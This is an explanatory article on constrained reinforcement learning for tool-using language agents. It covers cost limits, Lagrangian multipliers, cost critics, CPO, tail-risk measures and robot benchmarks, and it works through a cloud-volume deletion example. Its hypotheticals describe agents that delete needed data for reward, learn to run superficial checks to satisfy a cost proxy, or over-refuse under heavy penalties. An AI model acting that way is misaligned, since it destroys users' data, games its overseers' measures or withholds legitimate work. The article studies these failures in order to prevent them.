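# Constrained reinforcement learning for safe action in tool-using language agents

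## Tool-using agents, costs and limits

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a computer system to do a task well while keeping some measured harm under a stated limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system makes many attempts, each attempt earns a score, and training makes the better-scoring behavior more likely. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or rule-breaking separately from success. Much of the research behind it has used simulated robots that must reach a goal without hitting things.

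A newer candidate for constrained reinforcement learning is the language agent, a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling software tools and reading their output. Language agents now delete files, change database records and make payments. Their mistakes can be harder to correct than a chatbot's wrong answer, which a user can ignore. For example, a deleted database can't be recovered unless someone kept a copy.

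### An agent at work

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete unused storage from its cloud account because idle disks cost money every month. In 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, released a server that offers agents a tool called call_aws, which can run any of more than 15,000 operations with the user's credentials. Administrators can restrict the server to read-only operations, but then the agent couldn't delete the storage.

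The agent reads the instruction and writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. Software executes the call and returns a result. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to a chain in which the agent turns an input into an action and the tool turns the action into a result. In the storage task, a sensible first call lists the account's disks, which AWS calls volumes, and the reply comes back as text. In the sample reply in AWS's *describe-volumes*, one volume of 8 gibibytes has the state "in-use" and is attached to a virtual machine. Another, of 100 gibibytes and dating from February 2020, has the state "available", no attachments and an empty snapshot field.

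The second volume may still hold data the user needs, such as the only copy of last year's accounts, even though it appears to match the deletion request. Its "available" status means only that no machine is using it, according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume*. An empty snapshot field doesn't show whether a backup exists, because the field names only the saved copy from which the volume was created.

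At this point the agent could read the volume's tags, search for backups, ask the user, or simply issue the delete command. The sample reply in AWS's *DeleteVolume* documentation consists of a request number and the word "true". The reply would be the same whether the disk was empty or full of accounts. The agent adds it to everything it has received so far and writes its next call. This loop continues until the agent declares the task finished or gives up.

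Researchers call this situation partially observable. In the formulation of *ProgAgent* (2026), the agent receives an observation at each turn instead of the full state of its environment, and its tool calls may change that state. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text game in which the agent writes "go south" and learns that it is in front of a garden, while the rest of the game world stays hidden. In the storage task, the agent cannot see the most important fact, which is whether anybody still needs the data.

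### How training changes the agent

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule that picks the next action from what the agent has seen so far. For a language agent, the policy is the model being trained. A trajectory is the sequence of actions and replies in one attempt at a task. The reward is the number that measures success. In *ProgAgent*, for example, a program checks the outcome at the end of the attempt and returns a pass or a fail.

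A single pass or fail after thirty tool calls doesn't show which calls helped, which did nothing and which, if any, ruined the result. One way to estimate each call's contribution is to train a critic, a model that predicts what will follow from a given point in the trajectory, usually the reward still to come. Training then compares what happened with the critic's estimate and makes actions more likely if they turned out better than estimated and less likely if they turned out worse.

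Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long a standard algorithm for this kind of training, learns a critic alongside the policy. When developers apply PPO to language models, the critic is itself a large language model (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). It is typically as large as the policy and requires substantial additional memory and computation (*PVPO*, 2025).

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. *OR Else* (2026) traces it to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which later used the same approach at larger scale for its reasoning model R1. Under GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt is scored by subtracting the group's average reward from its own reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

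An agent might make four attempts at the storage task. Two check each idle volume carefully and clear the unused ones. A third deletes everything marked "available", including the accounts. The fourth stops and asks the user what the 100-gibibyte volume is for. A program that tests only whether idle volumes remain could award 1, 1, 1 and 0, assuming the careful attempts exempted the needed volume from the test, for example by tagging it. Subtracting the average of 0.75 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.43 gives each of the three finished attempts a score of about +0.58 and the attempt that asked a question about −1.73. Training then strengthens the reckless attempt as much as the careful ones, and it discourages asking.

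PPO would learn the same behavior from the same rewards, because the problem is what the program measures. The two algorithms differ in how precisely they can assign credit. GRPO gives one score to the whole attempt, and *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) points out that this group comparison cannot assign credit within an episode (a single attempt). With a good critic, PPO could in principle identify the call after which things went wrong.

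### Why harm gets its own number

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent destroys something may not deter it if the reward is large enough. Robot designers tried this method first. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated robot tasks, illustrates the problem with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable even after the fines.

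The same arithmetic applies to storage. Imagine that a careful policy finishes 60% of its tasks and never destroys needed data, while a policy of deleting every idle volume finishes 90% and destroys needed data in 10% of tasks. If a finished task earns one point and each loss subtracts one, the reckless policy averages 0.8 and the careful policy 0.6, so training favors the reckless policy. The careful policy scores higher only if the penalty exceeds three points. A designer could not calculate that threshold in advance, because the percentages emerge only from training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei make this their central complaint about blended scores in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym. They argue that a designer cannot convert a desired level of safety into the correct penalty before running the algorithm.

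The designer also can't simply choose an enormous penalty. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) warns that too large a penalty can keep an agent from exploring enough to learn the task. A language agent with this problem would probably over-refuse, declining or abandoning legitimate tasks for the sake of safety.

With a constraint, the designer states the acceptable outcome, such as losing needed data in at most one task in a thousand, and training adjusts the penalty until the agent meets that limit. The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the adjustable weight on cost is called the multiplier. Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which lowering the cost further brings no useful gain. A limit captures that point, unlike a penalty that always pushes the cost lower.

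Critics reply that the approach only moves the difficulty, since someone must still specify the cost function correctly, and an error in it produces an unsafe agent just as an error in the reward would. Ray and colleagues accept that costs must be specified, but they expect a good cost function to carry over from one task to another. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. A rule against destroying data that somebody needs is just as general, though violations are much harder to measure.

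Some research on language agents already scores safety and helpfulness separately. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) gives each trajectory both scores and adds quitting to the agent's available actions. Separate scores can show whether an agent became safer by acting better or by doing less.

### Three ways to use a cost

A developer who measures harm separately from reward, as a cost, can use that cost as a fixed penalty, as a constraint or as a run-time check. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark of simulated robots, includes the first two, which are training methods. PPOCost treats cost as negative reward with a fixed weight. PPOLag learns the weight during training so that the policy settles near a stated cost limit. Both methods use the cost only during training, so neither checks the actions that the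 finished agent proposes.

A run-time check tests a proposed action before execution, from outside the policy, and can block the action, alter it or refer it to a person. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) compares a penalty in the reward with a "safety layer" that corrects a simulated robot's action before it takes effect. Run-time checks suit language agents well because software executes a command only after the agent has finished writing it. In an example from the blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent chooses the delete_file tool, and a dialog lists the files before any are deleted.

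The training constraint and the run-time check complement each other. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, observes that constrained learning reduces the number of unsafe proposals and therefore the reliance on run-time intervention. It also cautions that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee safety in any single trajectory. An agent can keep its average cost under the limit and still delete the accounts once, so the run-time check remains necessary.

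One learned critic can serve both training and run-time checks. During training, a cost critic estimates the total future cost from a given situation or action, which helps to locate the call that led to the harm. At run time, a similar estimator can score the agent's next call before it is made. A risk critic estimates the probability that a violation will follow, and the system can stop any call for which that probability is too high. A fixed penalty does not provide a separate critic for harm. It mixes harm into the reward, and a critic trained on the mixture cannot distinguish a call that will fail the task from one that will destroy something. GRPO can account for cost by comparing the total cost of each attempt, but it does not train a critic, so a developer who wants one for run-time checks has to train it separately.

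### Sensed and described consequences

All of these uses depend on getting the cost right, which is considerably easier for robots than for language agents. In Safety Gym, the default cost is 1 at every step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile object or entering a hazardous area, and 0 otherwise. Tomilin and colleagues assign costs for collisions, exceeding a speed limit, rising above a set height, letting the wrong limb touch the ground and leaving a permitted region. A simulator can compute all of these costs from positions, speeds and contacts, and a sensor on a physical robot can often do the same.

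Ray and colleagues designed their robots' sensor readings so that small changes in the world produce small changes in the readings, which warn a robot as it approaches a pillar. Tool calls have no comparable measure of distance. Changing one character in a volume's identifier can turn a harmless deletion into a disaster, even though the text looks almost the same.

An agent's cost therefore usually has to be inferred from the tool's name, arguments, documentation and earlier replies, each of which can be misleading. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only hints, and a dishonest supplier can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, note that a database command may do more than read data even if it begins with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading.

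Some of the relevant facts may not appear in the text. Since November 2025, AWS customers have been able to recover deleted EBS volumes from a Recycle Bin, but only if a retention rule covers the volume and the retention period has not ended (*Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes*, 2025). The same delete command can therefore be reversible in one account but permanent in another. Waghmare and Sufi argue more generally that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake.

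A blanket ban on irreversible actions (those whose effects nobody can undo with the means available afterwards) would not solve the problem either. Ray and colleagues object that such a rule excludes good irreversible actions along with bad ones. The storage task, for example, calls for permanently deleting worthless data. Developers can partly get around the missing information during training by using a sandbox, a copy or simulation of real systems in which actions have no outside effect. There they can decide in advance which volumes matter and count the losses exactly, but the finished agent, working in a real account, has only the text.

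The question is whether constrained reinforcement learning can keep tool-using agents within safe limits over tasks of many steps. Theory helps show what meeting a cost limit would guarantee, and experiments with robots help show how closely training approaches that limit when the cost is accurate. Work on language models' answers tests the same methods on language models, but without actions that change anything. The most direct evidence comes from training agents that use tools and from critics that check their calls before execution. Both depend on how well text reveals what a call will do, which researchers can test separately. Recovery tests and records of real losses help show how much harm a wrong estimate can do, which matters because a limit that tolerates one mistake in a thousand is much less safe when nobody can reverse the mistake.

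## What constrained learning guarantees in theory

Eitan Altman set out the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) in a 1999 book of that name. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward at each step. A CMDP adds a cost at each step and a limit on the total. If J_R(π) is the average total reward of a policy π over many attempts, and J_C(π) is its average total cost, the problem is to

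maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. A designer who worries about several kinds of harm can give each one its own cost and its own limit.

The total usually includes a discount factor γ, a number just below 1 that shrinks later costs:

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here c₀ is the cost of the first action, c₁ is the cost of the second, and E is the average over tasks, the policy's random choices and the environment's responses. Discounting keeps the sum finite for a robot that runs forever. A language agent's tasks end, so a designer can set γ to 1 and count a deletion at the thirtieth tool call as heavily as one at the first.

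*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) fits language models into this framework by treating all the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. For a language agent, the natural action is a whole tool call. Because the state is only text, two accounts that have produced identical replies count as the same state, even if only one holds data the user needs. If 30% of the idle volumes that look the same in the text are still needed, the best prediction from the text is a 30% chance of harm for each one.

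### Predicting cost and risk

The basic form of the cost critic, V_C(s), is the average total cost still to come from a state s if the agent follows its current policy. A second form, Q_C(s, a), assumes that the agent takes a particular action a first and follows the policy afterward. The difference between them is the cost advantage:

A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s)

Suppose the agent has found an idle volume, and its current policy deletes the volume immediately half the time and looks for a backup first the other half. Immediate deletion leads to an average cost of 0.30 and checking first to 0.02, so the value of the state, V_C, is 0.16. Immediate deletion has a cost advantage of +0.14 and checking has one of −0.14, so training to reduce cost would shift the policy toward checking first. Chen and colleagues note that the constraint also has a simple form in terms of the critic, which is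 that the average of V_C over all starting states must not exceed the limit.

A risk critic estimates a probability instead of a total. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, a system for training robots on physical hardware, use the formula

Q = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q′]

where c is 1 if the current action is a violation and 0 otherwise, and Q′ is the risk of the next action. If the action is a violation, the second term vanishes and the risk is 1. If it is not, the risk is the discounted average risk of whatever the policy does next. Through repeated application of this rule, a violation at the end of a trajectory raises the estimated risk of the harmless-looking actions that led to it.

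The factor (1 − c) ensures that only the first violation counts. Without it, an agent that destroyed three needed volumes would have a total cost of 3, which can't be a probability.

Discounting makes Q understate the risk of distant violations. With γ equal to 1, Q is exactly the probability that the policy will eventually commit a violation. With γ equal to 0.9, a 30% risk that lies 20 calls ahead shrinks to less than 4%, and a check that stopped every call above 10% would let the agent proceed. Such discounting may suit a robot that can correct its course in the meantime, but it is a poor fit for a long software task in which an early call, such as marking volumes for automatic cleanup, leads to a loss much later.

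Both kinds of critic are specific to one policy, so if training changes how the agent behaves after a call, the old estimate for that call no longer applies. Shithil and Liu state that Q must stay below a tolerance, but they don't train the policy to satisfy this condition. They use it to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over. They offer no formal guarantee of zero violations, because the system learns both the critic and the recovery policy from limited data.

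### How the multiplier settles the trade-off

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to combine the reward and the constraint in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ can't be negative. If a policy exceeds the limit, J_C(π) − d is positive, and raising λ can make L arbitrarily low. If a policy stays within the limit, L is lowest when λ is 0, where it equals the reward. The policy whose lowest L over all allowed λ is highest therefore solves the original problem.

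For any fixed λ, the term λd is a constant that has no effect on which policy is best. What remains is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step. Training can therefore alternate between two updates. It improves the policy on r − λc for a while, and then it adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) gives this rule for simulated robots, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) describes the same alternation for training language models.

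Suppose that in one storage task out of five, the agent can take a shortcut by deleting every idle volume without checking. In those tasks the shortcut raises the success rate by 0.3, but half the time it destroys needed data, at a cost of 1. Its net value in training is 0.3 − 0.5λ, which falls to zero when λ reaches 0.6.

An agent that always takes the shortcut violates the rule in 10% of all tasks. Suppose the limit is 2% and the step size is 5. Each update then adds 5 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.4 to the multiplier. After one update the multiplier is 0.4 and the shortcut is still worth 0.1, so the agent keeps using it. After two updates the multiplier is 0.8 and the shortcut is worth −0.1, so training discourages it. Nobody had to know the break-even multiplier of 0.6 beforehand, which answers Ray and colleagues' complaint about fixed penalties.

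The designer still has to choose a step size. With a step size of 0.5, the multiplier would take 16 updates to pass 0.6, and the agent would keep destroying data in 10% of tasks until then.

### What the theorems promise

The alternating updates find the best policy for each multiplier and then look for the right multiplier. The original problem has these searches in the opposite order, and in general the order can change the answer. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that both orders give the same best value for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) credits the result for finite problems to Altman's book.

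The result is surprising because mathematicians normally prove such equivalences for convex problems, in which a blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and a CMDP is not convex in the policy. It becomes convex when one describes the policy by how often it reaches each state and takes each action there, rather than by its choices in each state. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of those frequencies, and a blend of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable.

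Slater's condition requires a policy whose average cost is strictly below the limit. Costs in this setting are never negative, so no policy can meet the condition when the limit is zero, and the standard theorems don't apply. The problem also gets harder as the limit approaches zero. According to *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024), the correct multiplier is at most 1 divided by the margin between the policy's cost and the limit. If a policy that never deletes anything is available, a 2% limit leaves a margin of 0.02, so the multiplier could be as high as 50. With a 0.1% limit, it could be as high as 1,000.

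Those are worst cases, and the real figure can be far lower. The same reasoning gives a tighter bound, which is the reward that the safest policy gives up, divided by its margin. In the storage example, the best allowed policy takes the shortcut in one-fifth of the tasks that offer it, which raises overall success by 0.012. Dividing 0.012 by the margin of 0.02 gives 0.6, which is exactly the point at which the shortcut stops being worthwhile.

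The theorems guarantee an average. An agent that meets a 2% limit will still destroy needed data in about 20 of every 1,000 tasks. Those losses may be spread unevenly, so the agent could be harmless in 98% of accounts and destructive in all the others. The average is also taken over the training tasks, so the same policy will exceed the limit if customers' accounts contain more needed data on idle volumes than the training accounts did.

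The guarantee doesn't cover the training period. In the example, the agent exceeds the limit fivefold until the second update takes effect. This is tolerable in a sandbox but is a good reason not to train this way in a live account.

Designers can build in a margin by training against a stricter limit than the one they need. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) proves that a suitably tightened constraint brings the violation to zero, again assuming that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. Zero violation means that the average cost doesn't exceed the limit at all, whereas weaker theorems allow a small excess. An agent can still do harm while keeping its average cost within the limit.

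### Why the updates can cycle

In the storage example, the multiplier keeps changing after the second update. Once it is at 0.8, the agent avoids the shortcut and its violation rate drops to zero. Each further update then lowers the multiplier by 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. Suppose the policy adapts fully at each update and breaks ties by avoiding the shortcut. The multiplier falls through 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.5, where the shortcut is again the better option, so the agent returns to it. The violation rate jumps back to 10%, and the multiplier rises to 0.9. The cycle then repeats every five updates.

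The agent takes the shortcut in one of those five updates, so its violation rate averages 2% over the cycle, which is exactly the limit, and the theorem holds. But four of the policies never take the shortcut, while the other always takes it and has a 10% violation rate, five times the limit. A developer who stopped training at an arbitrary moment would have a one-in-five chance of releasing the policy that exceeds the limit.

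Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, identify this as a general weakness of the method. The usual guarantee applies to a mixture of all the policies produced during training, with one drawn at random for each use. Developers almost never deploy such a mixture, because they would have to store a copy of the model from every update, and any single copy might break the limit badly. They deploy the last policy instead, which is the "last iterate" of the paper's title.

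The deeper cause is that the best policy for a CMDP generally has to randomize. In a test problem from Lu and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. The first earns a reward of 1 and adds nothing to the constraint value, while the second earns no reward and adds 1. The constraint value must average at least 0.7, so the best policy picks the first option 30% of the time. Always picking the first option would violate the constraint, and always picking the second would earn nothing. The standard method oscillated on this problem.

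Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that training may not find the right policy even with perfect multipliers. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two outer locations and as much of the remainder as it can at a central one. If the multipliers on the outer locations are below 1, the agent's best plan is to be at the center as often as possible, which is half the time. If one multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other, the best plan is to stay at that outer location forever. If both equal exactly 1, every step earns the same combined reward, so training doesn't favor the right policy, a coin toss at each step, over policies that violate the constraints.

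The storage agent is in the same position. At a multiplier of 0.6, the shortcut has a net value of zero, so the best policy, which takes it in one case in five, scores the same in training as always or never taking it.

Cycling can also come from the geometry of the updates. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple contest in which one update changes x to raise the product xy and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = 0 and y = 0, but in each round the two updates together move the point (x, y) at right angles to the direction of the solution, so the point circles the solution and drifts slightly away. With a step size of 0.1, its distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per round, or about 64% after 100 rounds. The average position can stay near the solution while the latest position moves outward.

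Li and colleagues' remedy is an "optimistic" update, which corrects each step using a prediction of the next gradient (the direction of improvement). They prove that the last policy then converges to the best one if training can choose freely among all probability distributions over answers. For real language models, which can represent only some of these distributions, they prove convergence to a neighborhood of the solution. The size of that neighborhood depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent. The proof concerns single answers scored by learned reward models, so it doesn't directly cover tasks with many tool calls.

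Lu and colleagues instead add a small bonus for randomness in the policy and a small pull on the multiplier toward zero, which stops the policy and the multiplier from swinging back and forth. Several earlier proofs for the last policy assumed that an attempt could begin in any state. For a language agent, that would mean starting training from every possible history of calls and replies. The new proof drops this assumption, but its guarantees cover only policies stored as tables and one simple family of mathematical functions, not neural networks.

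The guarantee can also require a very large amount of computation. In their analysis, the number of policy updates grows in proportion to 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the permitted error in reward and constraint. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 requires about 10 million updates, compared with 10^20 for an earlier method whose bound grows as 1/ε^10. But an error of 0.01 is ten times larger than a limit of one in a thousand, and reducing it to 0.001 raises the 10 million updates to around 30 billion. These are upper bounds, and training in practice may need far fewer updates, but a developer who stops early can't rely on the guarantee.

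Calvo-Fullana and colleagues go further and keep updating the multiplier after training. It rises after periods that exceed the limit and falls after periods below it, and the policy takes its current value as an input. Under their assumptions, the long-run average meets the limit with probability one. They describe the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements. This approach makes sense for a robot that must divide its time between places. For an agent with a deletion limit, however, a run of careful tasks would make the next reckless deletion more acceptable, and the user who loses data would get no benefit from the earlier restraint.

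### Limiting each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep every policy near the limit throughout training, and it computes the multiplier from scratch at each update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) compares CPO with the alternating method, which carries the multiplier over from one update to the next, so the multiplier may lag behind the policy.

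At each update, the algorithm collects trajectories with the current policy and uses the cost advantage to estimate what a slightly different policy would cost. The estimate for a new policy is

J_C(old policy) + (average cost advantage of the new policy's actions) / (1 − γ)

CPO then looks for the new policy with the highest estimated reward. The policy's estimated cost must be within the limit, and it must stay close to the old policy, inside a "trust region". It must stay close because the estimates are based on situations that the old policy reached. An agent that begins to delete volumes without looking will soon reach situations absent from that data, where the estimates will be wrong.

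Because the trust region bounds the change in behavior, Achiam and colleagues can also bound the error. After an update, the average cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γm / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the size of the trust region and m is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. This is a guarantee for each policy during training, which the alternating method lacks. It can be very loose, however. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and m = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. If the worst possible cost of a task is 1, a bound of 140 rules out nothing. The factor (1 − γ)² is responsible, so the bound is weakest when γ is close to 1, and long tasks need such a γ if late harm is to count.

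The practical algorithm departs further from the theory. It uses linear approximations of the reward and cost, then shortens the step until the estimated cost is acceptable. If no step inside the trust region satisfies the limit, it updates the policy only to reduce cost. The bound also doesn't account for errors from estimating advantages with a limited number of trajectories. For these reasons, Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety factor, and in their experiments they increase the cost by the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. They ran the algorithm on networks with thousands of parameters, whereas language models typically have billions.

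### When averages mislead

All of these guarantees limit average cost, and very different agents can have the same average. Suppose one payment agent overspends by $10 in 20% of its runs. Another sends $2,000 to the wrong recipient in 0.1% of its runs and is otherwise perfect. Each loses $2 per run on average, so both satisfy a limit of $2.

Measures of tail risk tell them apart by looking at the worst runs. A chance constraint limits how often the total cost C may exceed some level ℓ:

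P(C > ℓ) ≤ α

The related value at risk is the lowest level that the cost exceeds in no more than a fraction α of runs. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α. As Keswani and colleagues write it, CVaR is an integral over the quantiles of the cost:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dτ, for τ from 1 − α to 1

F⁻¹(τ) is the cost that a fraction τ of runs do not exceed. The worst 5% of the overspending agent's runs all lose $10, so its CVaR at 5% is $10. The misdirecting agent's worst 5% consists of the 0.1% of all runs that lose $2,000 and another 4.9% that lose nothing, so its CVaR, the average over these runs, is $40.

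| Measure | $10 lost in 20% of runs | $2,000 lost in 0.1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $2 | $2 |
| Value at risk, 5% | $10 | $0 |
| CVaR, 5% | $10 | $40 |
| CVaR, 1% | $10 | $200 |
| Probability of losing over $100 | 0 | 0.1% |

Value at risk at 5% ranks the misdirecting agent as safer because its losses occur in fewer than 5% of runs. A chance constraint on losses above $100 also ignores their size, so an agent that exceeds that limit in 0.1% of runs gets the same result whether it loses $2,000 or $2 million. CVaR reflects both the size and frequency of losses, but the result depends heavily on the fraction of worst runs chosen.

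A spectral risk measure gives every quantile a weight, with worse outcomes weighted at least as heavily as better ones, so it does not need a sharp cutoff. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Spreading all the weight evenly over the worst 5% gives CVaR. An equal blend of the two would score the overspending agent at $6 and the misdirecting agent at $21, so it penalizes the rare disaster but still counts frequent small losses.

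A limit on average cost restricts the tail only weakly. If costs are never negative and average at most d, the CVaR can be no greater than d/α. For a $2 limit and the worst 5%, this bound is $40, which is exactly the misdirecting agent's CVaR. Keswani and colleagues therefore use CVaR instead of average cost in the multiplier update. Their algorithm calculates it from the costs of recent attempts, so errors in the cost critic don't distort the multiplier.

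If cost is 1 when a run destroys needed data and 0 when it doesn't, average cost equals the probability of a violation, so an ordinary CMDP limit is already a chance constraint. Tail measures matter when the amount of harm varies, as it does with payments or the number of records deleted.

### Rare violations

A limit of one violation in a thousand runs is of little use unless someone can tell whether the agent meets it. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and training compares attempts in groups of eight, as GRPO might. About 0.8% of groups (1 − 0.999⁸) would then contain at least one violation, and the rest would contain no example of the behavior that training is meant to discourage.

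Updating the multiplier after each group works no better. With a step size of 5 and a limit of 0.1%, the multiplier falls by 0.005 after every group without a violation. About one group in 125 contains a violation, which brings the measured rate to 12.5% and raises the multiplier by about 0.62, more than the 0.6 needed to deter the shortcut in the storage example. A smaller step size or a longer average would smooth the jumps, but it would also slow the multiplier's response to a real change in behavior.

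Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, analyze how the relative error in an estimated violation rate grows as violations become rarer. If p is the probability of a violation and N is the number of trajectories, the estimate's variance divided by the square of the rate is proportional to 1/(pN). At a rate of 0.1%, the typical error with 1,000 trajectories is as large as the rate itself, and reducing it to a tenth of the rate takes about 100,000 trajectories. CVaR has the same weakness, with the tail fraction α in place of p. A window of 100 recent attempts has only about a 10% chance of including any of the misdirecting agent's $2,000 losses, so its calculated CVaR would usually be zero.

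Their own method, Canary, estimates tail risk from the mean and variance of the cost. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean μ and variance σ²:

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), when ℓ is above μ

Every trajectory with some cost contributes to the mean and variance, even if it never comes near the limit, so a robot that uses a little battery power at each step constantly provides information. The drawback is that the bound is conservative. For the misdirecting agent and a level of $100, the inequality gives an upper bound of 29% on the probability of violation, but the true probability is 0.1%. A designer who required a probability of at most 1% would therefore reject an agent that meets the requirement.

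Canary's stability also depends on costs being common, as Tangri and Calliess acknowledge. If an agent incurs no cost in 999 runs and destroys a database in the thousandth, the method gets almost no signal, and its relative variance grows just as it does when one simply counts violations.

Assuming that costs follow a bell curve would be worse. In two of the simulated robot tasks in the same paper, a bell curve with the observed mean and spread gave violation probabilities of about one in a billion and one in ten million. The actual rate was about two million times higher in the first task and 30,000 times higher in the second.

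The same arithmetic applies to testing the finished agent. After n independent runs without a violation, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the agent's violation rate is below 0.1% only if 0.999ⁿ is no more than 0.05, which requires at least 2,995 runs. A 2% limit requires only 149. If one violation occurs, the 0.1% limit requires about 4,700 runs in total, and even an agent with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without one. Strictly, each change to the policy requires a new test, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

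Developers can learn more from each run by assigning a cost to near misses, such as an attempt to delete a volume without checking for backups. The probability that Achiam and colleagues add to the cost similarly turns a rare all-or-nothing signal into a more gradual one. The limit then applies to a substitute for the harm, so an agent could learn to run a superficial check before every deletion.

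A sandbox can also make dangerous situations more common. Suppose that 1% of real tasks involve an idle volume whose data somebody needs, and that the agent would destroy the data in 10% of those, for an overall violation rate of 0.1%. If every test task contains such a volume, 29 runs without a violation are enough to show with 95% confidence that the agent fails in less than 10% of them. In training, a group of eight attempts at such tasks would contain a violation 57% of the time. This reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of about 100, but it works only if the developer knows how often the danger arises in real accounts and can plant dangers that resemble the real ones.

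## Evidence from robots and simulated control

Researchers have tested constrained reinforcement learning most in robotics and simulated control, where violations are usually frequent enough to measure. Simulated robots collide with things constantly, and the simulator records every collision and easily restarts the robot. These experiments show how closely training can approach a cost limit when violations are frequent and accurately measured.

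### Safety Gym

Safety Gym made this setting a standard test in 2019. A simulated robot must reach a goal, press the right button or push a box while avoiding hazards. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses two tasks in which each attempt lasts 1,000 steps. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, so the total cost is roughly the number of unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a cost and a multiplier. Ordinary PPO earned high rewards by ignoring the hazards. PPO-Lagrangian brought the cost down to around the limit but earned less reward. OpenAI reported that Lagrangian methods did "surprisingly better" than CPO, even though CPO has the stronger guarantee during training. The hardest tasks seemed to be beyond the techniques of the time.

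### Choosing and updating the multiplier

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the multiplier matters. They trained robots on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, using 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. Each setting had ten runs of 35 million steps.

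The best multiplier varied with both the task and the cost limit. In a task that rewards circling, lowering the limit made little difference to the reward until the limit fell to about 20, below which the reward dropped steeply. In a button-pressing task, each reduction in cost lowered the reward by about the same amount. A multiplier that suits one limit may therefore be a poor choice for another, even on the same task.

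Spoor and colleagues then compared the best fixed multiplier with two automatic updates, using two cost limits per task. The first was the plain update from the storage example, which responds to the excess cost that has built up over time. The second was PID control, which engineers use in systems such as cruise control. It can also respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising, so it can raise the multiplier before a large excess builds up.

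| Method | Highest reward within the limit | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed multiplier | 2 of 16 cases | 7 of 16 cases |
| Plain update | 7 of 16 cases | 4 of 16 cases |
| PID update | 6 of 16 cases | 7 of 16 cases |

In the remaining case, no method met the limit. The automatic updates did better overall than a fixed value that took 250 training runs per task to find, which supports the main practical argument for constraints. The plain update exceeded the limit by at most 11%. The PID update was less predictable, and in one task its average cost was 27 against a limit of 10.

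The averages also hide large differences between training runs. On one running task with a cost limit of 25, the PID update had an average cost of 16.8 and a standard deviation of 28.3. Costs can't be negative, so a spread that wide means at least one of the ten runs exceeded the limit. A developer usually releases a policy from a single run and could easily release one that exceeds the limit.

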